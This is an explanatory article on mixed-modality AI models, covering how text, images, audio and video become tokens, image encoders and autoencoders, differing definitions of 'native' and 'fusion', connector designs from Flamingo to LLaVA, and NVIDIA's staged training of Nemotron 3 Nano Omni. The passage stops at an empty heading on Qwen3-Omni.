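# Mixed-modality models: how text, images, audio, video and actions share one representation

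## What is a mixed-modality model?

A mixed-modality model is a single neural network that handles several kinds of data, called modalities. These include text, images, audio, video, and actions, such as the commands that move a robot arm. An ordinary language model takes in text and produces text. A mixed-modality model may take a photograph and a spoken question and produce a written answer, or take a camera image and an instruction and produce the commands for a movement.

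The word "single" matters in that definition because a product can offer the same services by connecting several networks. In such a pipeline, a central model sends a written request to a separate image generator, which works from those words alone. *Rho-1* (2026), the AI company Reka's announcement of a single-network system, presents the pipeline as the usual arrangement and lists two drawbacks: every handoff takes time, and every specialist network receives a narrow request instead of the full context.

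### Tokens, layers and training

Almost every current mixed-modality model is a transformer, a network that processes a sequence of tokens. To turn text into tokens, a program splits it into words and word fragments and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. These tokens are discrete. An image patch or a slice of sound can instead enter as a vector, a row of real numbers that doesn't come from a fixed list. These tokens are continuous. The transformer needs a vector of the same length at every position, so it looks up a learned embedding vector for each discrete token and multiplies each continuous token by a learned matrix to give it that length. Because words and image patches are then both vectors of the same length, the same layers can process them.

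The layers come in blocks, and each block has two main parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. From the vector of each token *i* the block computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys of all the tokens *j* that are open to it, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

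Here *d* is the number of entries in the query vector. If the query for the word "bus" in a question matches the keys of the patches that show a bus, attention adds information from those patches to the word's vector.

The feed-forward layer comes next and processes each token on its own, so a designer can give text and images separate feed-forward layers while they still share attention. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement by default in its experiments at Meta and New York University. Its standard model has 2.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers of a network), of which each token uses 1.5 billion.

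A new network has random parameters and produces nonsense. Next-token training improves it through prediction. At every position in a text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the penalty over the whole text is

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

The penalty is larger when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce it. A causal mask prevents the model from attending to later tokens in the text, since these would include the one it has to predict. The parts of an image have no such order, so Tong and colleagues let the tokens of one image attend to each other in both directions, as well as to everything before the image. The formula also requires a list of possible tokens, which continuous image vectors lack. To produce images, the team added flow matching,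 in which a network learns to turn noise into a picture step by step.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, and it uses huge amounts of general data. In one set of runs, Tong and colleagues used about a trillion tokens, half of them text. Fine-tuning is shorter, starts from the pretrained parameters, and uses examples that developers have picked for a purpose. The same team fine-tuned their models with a single pass through Cambrian-7M, a collection of visual instructions, before testing how well the models answered questions about pictures. After pretraining, developers also train models in how to hold a conversation and when to refuse a request, and it matters which modalities those examples cover.

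### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user photographs a concert poster and says aloud, "When does this start? Put it in my calendar." The app sends the photo and the recording to the model as a list of labelled parts. Google's developer guide *Image understanding* gives an example for Gemini 3.8 Flash with two parts, one of type "text" that contains the words "Caption this image." and one of type "image" that contains the picture file. A recording can be sent as another part.

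Software then turns each part into tokens. In the default set-up of *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 16-by-16 grid of 256 tokens. Systems that accept speech similarly divide it into short stretches of time. The software joins these tokens and the app developer's written instructions, which include a description of the available tools, into one sequence. This sequence goes through the backbone, the main transformer, which processes tokens of all modalities together. At the last position, the backbone produces a probability for every entry in the list of text tokens. The software picks an entry, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so the answer, "The concert starts at 8 pm", appears one token at a time.

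The model requests the calendar entry by the same process, producing more tokens. These form a tool call, which gives the name of the calendar tool, a date and a time in an agreed format. A program outside the network recognises the format, creates the entry and feeds a confirmation back as new tokens. The network only outputs text, and the outside program determines whether that text has any effect in the world. If the time on the poster was actually 6 pm, the wrong time also goes into the calendar, unless someone has built a check into the program.

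### Encoders and timing

The poster reached the backbone as a few hundred vectors. A designer can produce such vectors by cutting the image into patches and passing each through a single learned matrix. Alternatively, the designer can use a separate encoder, a whole network, usually trained beforehand, whose output vectors already carry information about what the picture shows. Models also differ in when their parts first trained together. Under joint training, the backbone learns from several modalities together from the start or nearly so. Under late alignment, developers first train a language model on text, then add the other modalities. A model's structure doesn't determine its training history, but much of the literature assumes that a model with an encoder was assembled late and that a model without one learned everything at once.

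A jointly trained model can still rely on a separately pretrained encoder. Tong and colleagues jointly train a backbone on text and visual data, starting from random parameters, but the images reach it through SigLIP 2, an encoder already trained on images and text, whose parameters stay frozen throughout. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also pairs a jointly trained backbone with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder.

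Tong and colleagues also varied the encoder while keeping the joint training. They tried SigLIP 2, encoders trained on images without captions, the compression networks common in image generators, and no encoder at all, with the raw colour values of each 14-by-14-pixel patch as the input. Every version predicted text about as well as a model trained on text alone, and the raw-pixel version did slightly better than the rest. However, the raw-pixel version generated lower-quality images than the SigLIP 2 version and was also worse, by a smaller margin, at answering questions about pictures.

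The team started from scratch because, with a pretrained language model, they couldn't have told what the joint training contributed and what the model already knew. Their default design solves only part of that problem, since it uses SigLIP 2, which has already learned which words go with which images. Only the raw-pixel version starts without either kind of pretrained knowledge.

A developer can also take a trained language model, add a new matrix for raw image patches and continue training, which gives late alignment without a separate encoder.

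### What "native" and "fusion" mean

The popular labels "early fusion", "late fusion" and "native" blur this distinction. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, an Apple and Sorbonne University study of 457 trained models, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) use "native" to describe how a model was trained and "fusion" to describe its structure. A native model is trained from scratch on all modalities at once, with no pretrained language model or image encoder. In early fusion, raw image patches enter the main transformer through little more than a linear layer, while in late fusion a separate component processes the image first. A late-fusion model can therefore be native, and the study mainly compares native early-fusion models with native late-fusion models.

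*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap led by the Chinese company Tencent, treats "native" as a property of the architecture, so a late-fusion model cannot be native. It defines late fusion as encoders attached to a language model through connecting layers, with an output component added at the end. It divides native models into mid-fusion and early fusion. In mid-fusion, features from separate encoders enter the intermediate layers of a joint backbone. In early fusion, one transformer receives all modalities through a common tokenisation, with no independent, frozen encoders.

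The definition of mid-fusion is hard to apply. The roadmap lists Meta's Llama 4 as native and describes it as having an image encoder whose output joins the text from the earliest layers. This design fits neither definition well, because the encoder is at odds with early fusion and the early joining is at odds with mid-fusion. The entries marked "closest match" in the table below are similarly uncertain judgements.

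| Design | In the terms of Shukor and colleagues | In the terms of An and colleagues | Plain description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished language model connected to a pretrained image encoder | late fusion, not native | late fusion, not native | separate encoder, late alignment |
| Encoder and backbone trained together from scratch | late fusion, native | mid-fusion, native (closest match) | separate encoder, joint training |
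| Backbone trained from scratch behind a frozen, pretrained encoder | late fusion, not native | mid-fusion, native (closest match) | separate encoder, joint training |
| Raw patches into one transformer, trained from scratch | early fusion, native | early fusion, native | no separate encoder, joint training |

Companies use "native" even more loosely. In October 2026 the French company Mistral introduced Mistral Large 4 as "natively multimodal". Mistral's documentation lists a vision encoder of 1.6 billion parameters beside a total of 1.05 trillion. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the company trained the model from scratch over roughly two months. This means Mistral did not start from an existing language model, but it does not establish whether images were in the training data from the start or added near the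 end.

The plain descriptions in the table's last column avoid these clashes. "Early fusion" and "late fusion" are usable only when the writer says whose definition applies, and "native" is best used only in quotations.

### What goes in and what comes out

A model's inputs and outputs are easier to establish because makers publish them. An and colleagues sort models into those that output only text, those that output one other modality, and those that take in and output several. They place Qwen3-Omni in the second group, although it outputs both text and speech. Counting the outputs listed on a system's own page gives a clearer classification.

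Many of the largest models output only text. Mistral Large 4 is one, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes another, which accepts text, images, audio and video. A model that outputs only text can do more than converse, as the calendar example showed. Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a robotics model that Google DeepMind (2026) documented in July, takes the same four inputs and outputs only text, so another system has to turn its output into motion. Among the open or well-documented models in the roadmap, the largest with text-only output is Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, and the largest in the several-outputs class is LongCat-Next, with 68.5 billion.

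Google's Gemini Omni family belongs mainly with the systems that have one other output. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the first version accepts text, images, audio and video and produces video with sound. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Omni*, has the slogan "Create anything from any input – starting with video", and video was still the output in November, when *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced 15-second clips. The classification depends on the source, however, because Google Cloud's developer page, *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview*, lists text and video as outputs and marks audio as unsupported. These lists describe the product on sale, and the underlying network may be capable of more.

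Rho-1, a 19-billion-parameter model that Reka released as a research preview in October 2026, was trained from scratch to take in and generate text, images and video. It also represents robot actions as tokens in the same sequence. In a published session, a user asks for a picture of a lighthouse, a box around the lighthouse, an animation of the picture, the same video in a snowstorm, and a written comparison of the two videos. Reka states that the model did this without tool calls or a second model. One stream of layers handles text and finished images, another handles the image being generated, and the two share attention. The session, which Reka selected, shows that one network can do all these tasks, but it doesn't measure how well Rho-1 does each one compared with a specialist model.

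Google still divides the work among several models. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* had separate entries for Gemini 4 Argon, the image model Nano Banana 2.1, Gemini 3.8 Audio, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, the music model Lyria 3.5 and several robotics models. A chat app that produces text, images and speech may therefore use a pipeline of separate networks, even when each network is itself a mixed-modality model.

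## How do images, sound and video become tokens?

The backbone can use only the information in its tokens. If converting the concert poster to tokens blurs a small "8" so that it could be a "6", later layers can't reliably recover the time. A designer therefore has to decide how many tokens to use for a picture or a second of sound, and which details those tokens should keep.

### Raw patches

The simplest method starts from the pixels. Dividing a 224-by-224-pixel image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels gives a 16-by-16 grid of 256 patches, each of which becomes one token. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. A learned layer turns these numbers into a vector for the backbone. In the default model of *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, that vector has 2,048 numbers, so the layer can keep all the information in the patch.

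Larger patches produce fewer tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that takes in patches of 48 by 48 pixels. A video frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels contains about 4,700 patches of the smaller size but only 400 of the larger. A 48-by-48 patch holds 6,912 numbers and this model's vectors have only 3,840, so the matrix has to discard some information. The model also adds a vector for each patch's coordinates, because the backbone couldn't otherwise distinguish the top left corner from the bottom right.

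A raw patch records only colours, so the backbone has to identify the object they belong to. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) found in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* that the early layers of Gemma 4 12B come to act as a built-in encoder.

### Features that carry meaning

A separate encoder does much of this work before the backbone starts. The image encoder is usually a transformer itself. It divides the picture into patches, passes information between them through many layers of attention, and outputs one vector, called a feature, for each patch. Among these encoders, SigLIP 2 was trained on pictures paired with captions, while DINOv2 was trained on pictures alone, by learning to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture.

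Researchers use a linear probe to measure how much meaning such features carry. They freeze the encoder and train a single linear layer on its features to name the object in a photograph. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.5% accuracy for a mid-sized DINOv2 and 79.1% for a SigLIP 2 of similar size on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories.

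Later layers of the encoder capture more of a picture's meaning but keep less of its detail. Tong and colleagues applied the probe to every layer of a larger SigLIP 2 and trained decoders to rebuild the picture from each layer's output. From the first layer to the last, the probe's accuracy rose from 12.8% to 86.3%, while the quality of the rebuilt picture fell from 29.6 to 20.9 decibels, which means about seven times as much squared error. They note that training the decoders on more data could narrow the gap in picture quality.

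### Latents from an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together to preserve a picture's appearance. The encoder compresses the picture into a small grid of numbers, called latents, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from them. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each latent, and the decoder receives a random sample from that distribution. The decoder therefore learns to tolerate latents that are slightly off, which helps when they come from a generator.

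SD-VAE, the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion, compresses a 256-by-256-pixel image into a 32-by-32 grid with four numbers at each position. This reduces 196,608 numbers to 4,096, a factor of 48, so generation takes much less computation. Tong and colleagues merged each two-by-two square of neighbouring positions into one token, which gave 256 tokens per image.

This training doesn't reward the encoder for distinguishing kinds of objects, such as dogs and sofas. Zheng and colleagues report that a linear probe on SD-VAE latents classifies only about 8% of ImageNet images correctly.

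### Discrete codes

Patches, features and latents are all continuous. A discrete tokeniser adds a rounding step called vector quantisation. It keeps a codebook, a fixed list of learned vectors $e_1, \ldots, e_K$. For each block of the picture, an encoder produces a vector $z$, and the tokeniser picks the nearest entry in the codebook:

$$k^* = \arg\min_{k} \lVert z - e_k \rVert^2$$

The number $k^*$ is the token. A decoder can approximately rebuild the picture from the vectors $e_{k^*}$ for all blocks. Ordinary training updates only the codes that the tokeniser picks, so many others can stay unused, or "dead".

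The rounding makes it possible to calculate how much of a picture survives. Chameleon, a 2024 model from Meta, turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192, as Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) report in *MoMa*. Since 8,192 is 2 to the power of 13, a token carries at most 13 bits:

$$1{,}024 \times \log_2 8{,}192 = 13{,}312 \text{ bits}$$

$$512 \times 512 \times 3 \times 8 = 6{,}291{,}456 \text{ bits}$$

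The second figure is the size of the raw picture, with eight bits for each colour value. The tokens take up 1,664 bytes, or about one bit for every 473 in the raw picture. This ratio exaggerates the loss, because neighbouring pixels are usually alike and ordinary image compression also removes a great deal. Still, 1,664 bytes can't preserve a page of small print exactly. The decoder fills in plausible detail, so the reconstructed letters can look sharp but be wrong.

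The information in each token grows slowly with codebook size. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss model of the same name with 131,072 image codes, sixteen times as many as Chameleon. This adds only four bits per token, for a total of 17,408 bits for an image of the same size. The tokeniser comes from another model, Emu3.5, and its training method keeps most of the large codebook in use. The earlier Emu3 tokeniser assigned a code to every 8-by-8 block instead of every 16-by-16 block, so it needed four times as many tokens.

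Residual quantisation adds bits more efficiently by rounding several times. The first codebook gives a rough approximation of $z$, the second approximates the error that remains, and so on. With $r_0 = z$, step $m$ is

$$k_m = \arg\min_k \lVert r_{m-1} - e^{(m)}_k \rVert^2, \qquad r_m = r_{m-1} - e^{(m)}_{k_m}$$

and the sum of the chosen vectors stands in for $z$. Eight codebooks of 1,024 entries store 8,192 vectors, the same number as Chameleon's single codebook, but together they carry 80 bits per position instead of 13. The backbone then has eight codes to predict at each position. For its discrete image set-up, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* uses an extra component that predicts them one after another.

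An and colleagues observe that leading models for image comprehension mostly use continuous features, because rounding them to discrete codes loses information. Discrete codes still have practical advantages. The next-token formula applies to them unchanged, so a model can learn from pictures without captions by predicting the next code. Xu and colleagues trained Apertus this way in its first stage, then switched to predicting only text. They also converted all their pictures to codes once, before training, and the multimodal run processed text and media as fast as a text-only run. They rejected a lower-precision number format because it would have changed 7% of the image codes.

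### Sound

A computer receives sound as a waveform, a series of air-pressure readings, often 16,000 or 24,000 a second. Gemma 4 12B treats the waveform much like raw pixels. It cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond pieces and multiplies the 640 readings in each piece by one matrix to make a token, which gives 25 tokens a second.

Most models that take in speech encode it from a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy in each frequency band over time. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a current example. Software computes the energy in 128 bands every 10 milliseconds, which gives 100 spectrogram columns a second. Convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring values, then reduce every sixteen columns to one, and attention layers turn the result into 6.25 tokens a second. The encoder in the previous version, Qwen3-Omni, produced 12.5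 tokens a second, according to *OmniCodec* (2026).

Alibaba trained the new encoder on 40 million hours of recordings paired with transcripts from a speech recogniser. This training rewards the encoder for capturing the words but doesn't directly reward it for preserving the echo of a room, and it provides no way to turn the tokens back into sound.

A neural codec converts sound into tokens. Like an image autoencoder, it has an encoder, a quantiser and a decoder, which developers train to reproduce the waveform. Many codecs use residual quantisation, in which each codebook encodes the error left by the ones before it. *Probing Low Frame Rate Degradation in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026) tests versions with twelve codebooks of 1,024 entries, which use 120 bits for each frame, or slice of time. That is 6,000 bits a second at 50 frames a second and 750 at 6.25 frames, compared with 256,000 for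 a waveform with 16,000 readings a second at 16 bits each. The low rate also affected training, because a clip of the usual length contained only two frames, compared with 19 at the higher rate. Poor sound from a codec with a low frame rate may therefore be partly a result of how developers train it.

A single frame of audio can become several tokens. *MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer* (2026) lists a codec, XY-Tokenizer, that produces 12.5 frames a second with eight codes each, so a model that gave each code its own position would need 100 positions a second. Xu and colleagues avoided this in Apertus 1.5 by choosing a codec with a single codebook of 4,096 entries, so they could leave their text-training software unchanged.

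| System | Content of one token | Tokens per second | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni, input | encoder feature for 160 milliseconds | 6.25 | 375 |
| Gemma 4 12B, input | 640 raw readings | 25 | 1,500 |
| Apertus 1.5, input | one of 4,096 codes | 40 | 2,400 |
| XY-Tokenizer, one position per code | one of eight residual codes | 100 | 6,000 |

Qwen3.5-Omni uses encoder features for the sound it receives and residual codes for the speech it produces. A main component writes the text of the answer. A second component predicts the codes from that text and the main component's internal vectors, and a decoder turns each frame of codes into sound as it arrives. A second of speech takes many more codes than words, so the speech can get out of step with the text. According to the report, this mismatch causes skipped words and mispronunciations. To address this, the model limits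 how far the speech codes can run ahead of the text.

### Video and the token budget

Each frame sampled from a video needs its own tokens, so the total grows quickly. At 256 tokens a frame and one frame a second, a minute of video takes 60 × 256 = 15,360 tokens and an hour takes more than 900,000. Qwen3.5-Omni accepts about 256,000 tokens, which its developers say is enough for ten hours of audio but only 400 seconds of 720p video at one frame a second.

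One way to reduce the number of tokens in a video is to use fewer for each frame. The Gemma 4 models with image encoders have five settings, from 70 to 1,120 tokens per picture. At one frame a second, a minute of video takes 4,200 tokens at the lowest setting and 67,200 at the highest. Shrinking each frame first can also reduce the number of tokens. Tong and colleagues reduced every frame to 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, a letter 20 pixels tall in a 720-line frame would be about six pixels tall, close to illegible.

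Skipping frames saves more. Sampling a 30-frame-per-second video once a second discards 29 of every 30 frames. A gesture that lasts a fifth of a second has a one-in-five chance of appearing in a sampled frame. Sampling can also miss the cause of an event. If one frame shows a glass on a table and the next shows it in pieces on the floor, the frames don't show whether it slipped or somebody pushed it. Encoding each frame separately, as Tong and colleagues did, makes this worse because no single token describes a movement, so the backbone has to infer motion by comparing frames.

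Some designs reduce these losses. Qwen3.5-Omni varies the frame rate but still produces an audio token every 160 milliseconds, so it may capture the sound of the glass crashing even if the frames miss the fall. Because the frames come at irregular intervals, the model also needs information about how much time separates them. An earlier version encoded the time in each token's position number, which left large gaps in the numbering of long videos. The current version inserts the time in seconds as ordinary text before each piece of video.

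Models can also compress a video's soundtrack to stay within the token budget. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model that uses 25 audio tokens a second for a recording but compresses them to one a second when the sound belongs to a video, so each token has to summarise a full second of sound.

### One kind of image token or two?

A model that both answers questions about pictures and generates them needs tokens that carry meaning and a way to produce pixels from tokens. For years, most designers assumed that no single kind of token could serve both purposes. Features such as SigLIP 2's seemed to have lost too much detail to rebuild a picture. They also seemed too large for a generator to produce reliably, because each token has hundreds of numbers, compared with four per position in SD-VAE. DeepSeek's Janus therefore uses one encoder for understanding pictures and another for generating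 them.

Representation autoencoders cast doubt on both assumptions. Zheng and colleagues froze already trained encoders and trained only a decoder to turn their features back into pixels. The training penalised differences in pixel values and visual appearance, and used another network trained to distinguish rebuilt pictures from real ones. The team scored the results with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of pictures and is lower when they are more alike. Rebuilt pictures scored 0.62 with SD-VAE, 0.53 with SigLIP 2 and 0.49 with DINOv2.

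So much detail can survive because the encoder rearranges the information without having to fit it into fewer numbers. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes 256 features of 768 numbers each, or 196,608 numbers, exactly as many as the raw colour values. However, FID compares whole sets of pictures, so a good score shows that the rebuilt pictures look natural, but the exact letters on a given street sign may still be lost. The layer-by-layer test of SigLIP 2 compared each picture with its own original and showed a clear loss of detail.

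Generating such features was harder than decoding them. Standard image generators did worse with DINOv2 features than with SD-VAE latents. Even a large one scored an FID of 23.1, against 7.1 with the latents. Zheng and colleagues traced part of the problem to the width of the network, the length of its internal vectors. In flow matching, the network receives a mixture of a clean feature $x$ and random noise $\varepsilon$, and has to predict the direction between them:

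$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\varepsilon, \qquad \text{target} = \varepsilon - x$$

The noise varies independently in all $n$ entries of the feature. If the network's width $d$ is smaller than $n$, its prediction can vary in only $d$ directions, so it misses the noise in the rest. For a network learning just one picture, the team proved that the average error is at least $(n-d)/n$. With $n = 768$ and $d = 384$, the bound is 0.5, and the measured error was 0.52. Doubling the number of layers didn't help, but widening the network to 768 did. With a wider design, a noise schedule suited to long features and a decoder trained on slightly noisy input, the FID for generated pictures fell to 1.51.

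Tong and colleagues then tested the idea inside a full mixed-modality model. The encoders they compared included SigLIP 2, two trained without captions (DINOv2 and the similar WebSSL), and two autoencoders (SD-VAE and the newer one from the image generator FLUX.1). Each version of the model received 256 tokens per picture. The encoders trained to capture meaning beat the autoencoders at answering questions about pictures, as most researchers would have expected, but they were also better for generating pictures. On DPG-Bench, which checks whether a generated picture matches a long description, SigLIP 2 scored 0.57, FLUX.1 0.50 and SD-VAE 0.47. On a test of generating pictures that require world knowledge, models with encoders trained to capture meaning scored three to four times as high as those with autoencoders.

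The raw-pixel version is also evidence against the old assumption, since one set of raw patches served both purposes to some degree. This version came close to SigLIP 2 on visual questions.

SigLIP 2's training on captions can't fully explain its lead over the autoencoders, since the team reports that DINOv2 and WebSSL, which train without captions, also beat the autoencoders. Other research had already found DINOv2 features useful for image generation. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes REPA, a method that sped up an image generator's training more than 17-fold by training its middle layers to match those features.

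Tong and colleagues also built a Janus-style double encoder, with SigLIP 2 for understanding and SD-VAE for generation. It did worse than SigLIP 2 alone, both at predicting text and on DPG-Bench. SD-VAE scored lowest of the encoders in that comparison, so a double encoder with a better autoencoder might have done better.

The best argument for a second encoder is that some tasks need exact detail. DPG-Bench tests whether a picture fits a description, but a user who asks a model to remove a lamp post from a family photograph also wants the faces to stay the same, and that requires detail missing from SigLIP 2's last layer. The same survey reports a similar limit in the REPA research, where matching DINOv2 features helped early in training but could do harm later, when the generator needed fine detail that those features didn't contain. Tong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest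 combining features from several layers of one encoder, which would recover detail but complicate the design.

Text and images can still help each other during training when a model uses a double encoder. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* measured this with deliberately simple data. Adding simple text reduced image generation error by 2 to 3% with both a double encoder and raw pixels. Adding simple pictures also improved text prediction with both, but the gain was about eleven times as large with raw pixels.

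## How is a separately trained encoder connected to a language model?

An image encoder and a language model that were trained separately don't share a representation. A language model that has only processed text can't use the encoder's vector for a patch of fur, even if the vector has the right length. Late alignment therefore needs a connector, a component that turns the encoder's features into vectors the language model can use. This conversion is easier if the encoder has already learned to match images with text.

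### Training the encoder on captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's encoder CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million pictures with captions from the internet and at first trained a network to predict each caption word by word. The network learned slowly because people describe the same picture in many ways. It learned far more efficiently when they trained it to pick the right caption from many.

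This is contrastive training. An image encoder turns each picture into one vector, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. The loss compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Suppose a batch has only two pairs, with these similarities:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bus" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Photo of the bus | 0.15 | 0.35 |

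CLIP multiplies the similarities by a learned number, here 10, and turns each row into probabilities. The dog photo's scores of 3 and 1 give its true caption a probability of 88%, and the bus photo's scores happen to give the same figure. The columns show how well each caption picks out its photo: 82% for the dog caption and 92% for the bus caption. With $s_{ij}$ for the multiplied similarity of picture *i* and caption *j*, the loss over *N* pairs is

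$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

which comes to about 0.13 here. Training lowers it by pulling true pairs together and pushing the others apart.

If these were the only two captions, detecting wheels would be enough to match them to their pictures. CLIP's batches each had 32,768 pairs, or more than a billion possible combinations of image and caption. Many batches contained other dogs and other beaches, so the encoder had to capture finer differences. But the loss rewards only details that help match a picture to its caption, and the start time on a concert poster seldom helps.

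SigLIP 2, the encoder in several of the experiments described earlier, replaces the competition between captions with a separate yes-or-no decision for every combination of image and caption. The two-pair batch has four combinations, two to accept and two to reject. This loss still acts on one vector for the whole image, whereas a language model usually receives a feature for each patch. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds tasks that improve the patch features. A temporary decoder learns to write captions and locate the objects they mention, and late in training the encoder also learns to predict the features of hidden patches.

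### From cross-attention to a small projection

The early connectors were elaborate. *Flamingo* (2022) kept the language model frozen and inserted new cross-attention layers between its blocks. In these layers the queries come from the text tokens and the keys and values come from the image features *Z*. In simplified form, each new layer updates the text vectors *h* as follows:

$$h \leftarrow h + \tanh(\alpha)\cdot \text{CrossAttention}(h, Z)$$

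The learned number α starts at zero, so the model at first produces exactly the same output as the original language model. Visual information affects the output only as training moves α away from zero.

*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts a small transformer between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model, without adding layers inside the language model. The transformer has 32 learned query vectors, which gather information from the image features by cross-attention. Its output is 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, about a tenth the size of the features from one of the image encoders used. BLIP-2 correctly answered 65.0% of the questions in a standard test about pictures, against 56.3% for the largest Flamingo, even though BLIP-2 had 54 times fewer trainable parameters. Flamingo did better on questions that also require outside knowledge, and Li and colleagues suspect this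 is because its much larger language model contains more knowledge.

A few months later came LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. Its connector is a single learned matrix:

$$H = W \cdot Z$$

Each patch feature in *Z* becomes one token in *H*, and these tokens are placed in the same sequence as the text tokens. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes 256 tokens instead of BLIP-2's 32, but the connector no longer has to learn what to leave out. According to *StableLLaVA* (2023), LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a two-layer network and enlarged the pictures to 336 by 336 pixels. The overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents LLaVA as the minimal template for this kind of model.

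Current systems have largely kept LLaVA's approach. The model in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) uses small projection networks for both images and sound. It also merges neighbouring image features to save tokens, a milder form of BLIP-2's compression. Some research still uses Flamingo's idea of adding visual information deep inside the language model. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) takes features from every fourth layer of a CLIP encoder and feeds them into every fourth layer of the language model, so that the language model doesn't rely only on the encoder's final features.

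### What to freeze, and when

LLaVA also set the usual order of training. In the first stage, Liu and colleagues trained only the matrix, on 595,000 pictures with captions. In the second, they trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) 100 times lower. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the answers from captions and object coordinates. The encoder stayed frozen in both stages.

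The order of training matters because a new connector has random parameters, so its first image tokens are noise to the language model. If every parameter can change, training reduces the error partly by adapting the language model to that noise, which can overwrite parameters that support grammar, facts or arithmetic. A training set of captions contains little that would penalise the loss of these abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training the connector first avoids the worst of the noise, a low learning rate limits later changes to the language model, and adding text-only examples penalises forgetting.

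Alibaba's Qwen Team warns in its *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) that if an encoder and its connector are trained together while the language model is frozen, the encoder may learn to compensate for the language model's weaknesses and become worse at perception. The team therefore trains the connectors first and then the encoders. NVIDIA, however, trains its audio encoder and connector together with the language model frozen, after a warm-up for the connector, so practice isn't settled.

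### Nemotron 3 Nano Omni

NVIDIA's model, released in April 2026, accepts text, images, video and sound and outputs text. Its language model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward layers, so each token uses about 3 billion of the model's 30 billion parameters.

The vision encoder, C-RADIOv4-H, roughly keeps the picture's original proportions and divides it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels gives 1,024 patches, and the maximum is 13,312. The software then merges every four features into one, so the language model receives 256 to 3,328 tokens per picture. The audio encoder, Parakeet, comes from a speech recogniser and produces 12.5 tokens per second of audio.

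Two further methods reduce the number of video tokens. The vision encoder fuses every two frames, and an optional step compares each image token with the one at the same position a moment earlier and drops those that changed least. Together they cut a 512-frame video from about 141,000 tokens to 42,000 and shortened the wait for the first word of the answer by a third, while average accuracy on four video tests fell by less than half a point. But dropping 90% of the tokens instead of half lowered the score on a long-video test from 65.7 to 59.8.

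NVIDIA connected these parts in seven stages of supervised training:

| Stage | Parts in training | Main data | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | vision connector | captions, documents, questions about pictures | 15.5 |
| 1 | vision encoder and connector, language model | instructions with images, video and text | 214.8 |
| 2 | audio connector | speech with transcripts | 11.4 |
| 3 | audio encoder and connector | speech, music, other sounds | 100.5 |
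| 4 | everything | all modalities | 57.3 |
| 5 | everything | longer videos, often with sound | 33.5 |
| 6 | everything except the audio parts | long documents | 34.0 |

After the connector's warm-up, stage 1 unfreezes the vision encoder and the language model and trains them together at a twentieth of the learning rate used in that warm-up. The language model is frozen again while the audio parts are trained. Several rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, come next, and two of them use only text.

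The language model kept most of its text skills. The finished model scored lower than the original language model on five of eight text tests and higher on three. The largest drop was in competition mathematics, from 89.1 to 82.1, and the largest gain was on long documents, from 35.9 to 41.0. These figures can't isolate the effect of adding images and sound, because the extra training also included new text examples.

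### Qwen3-Omni

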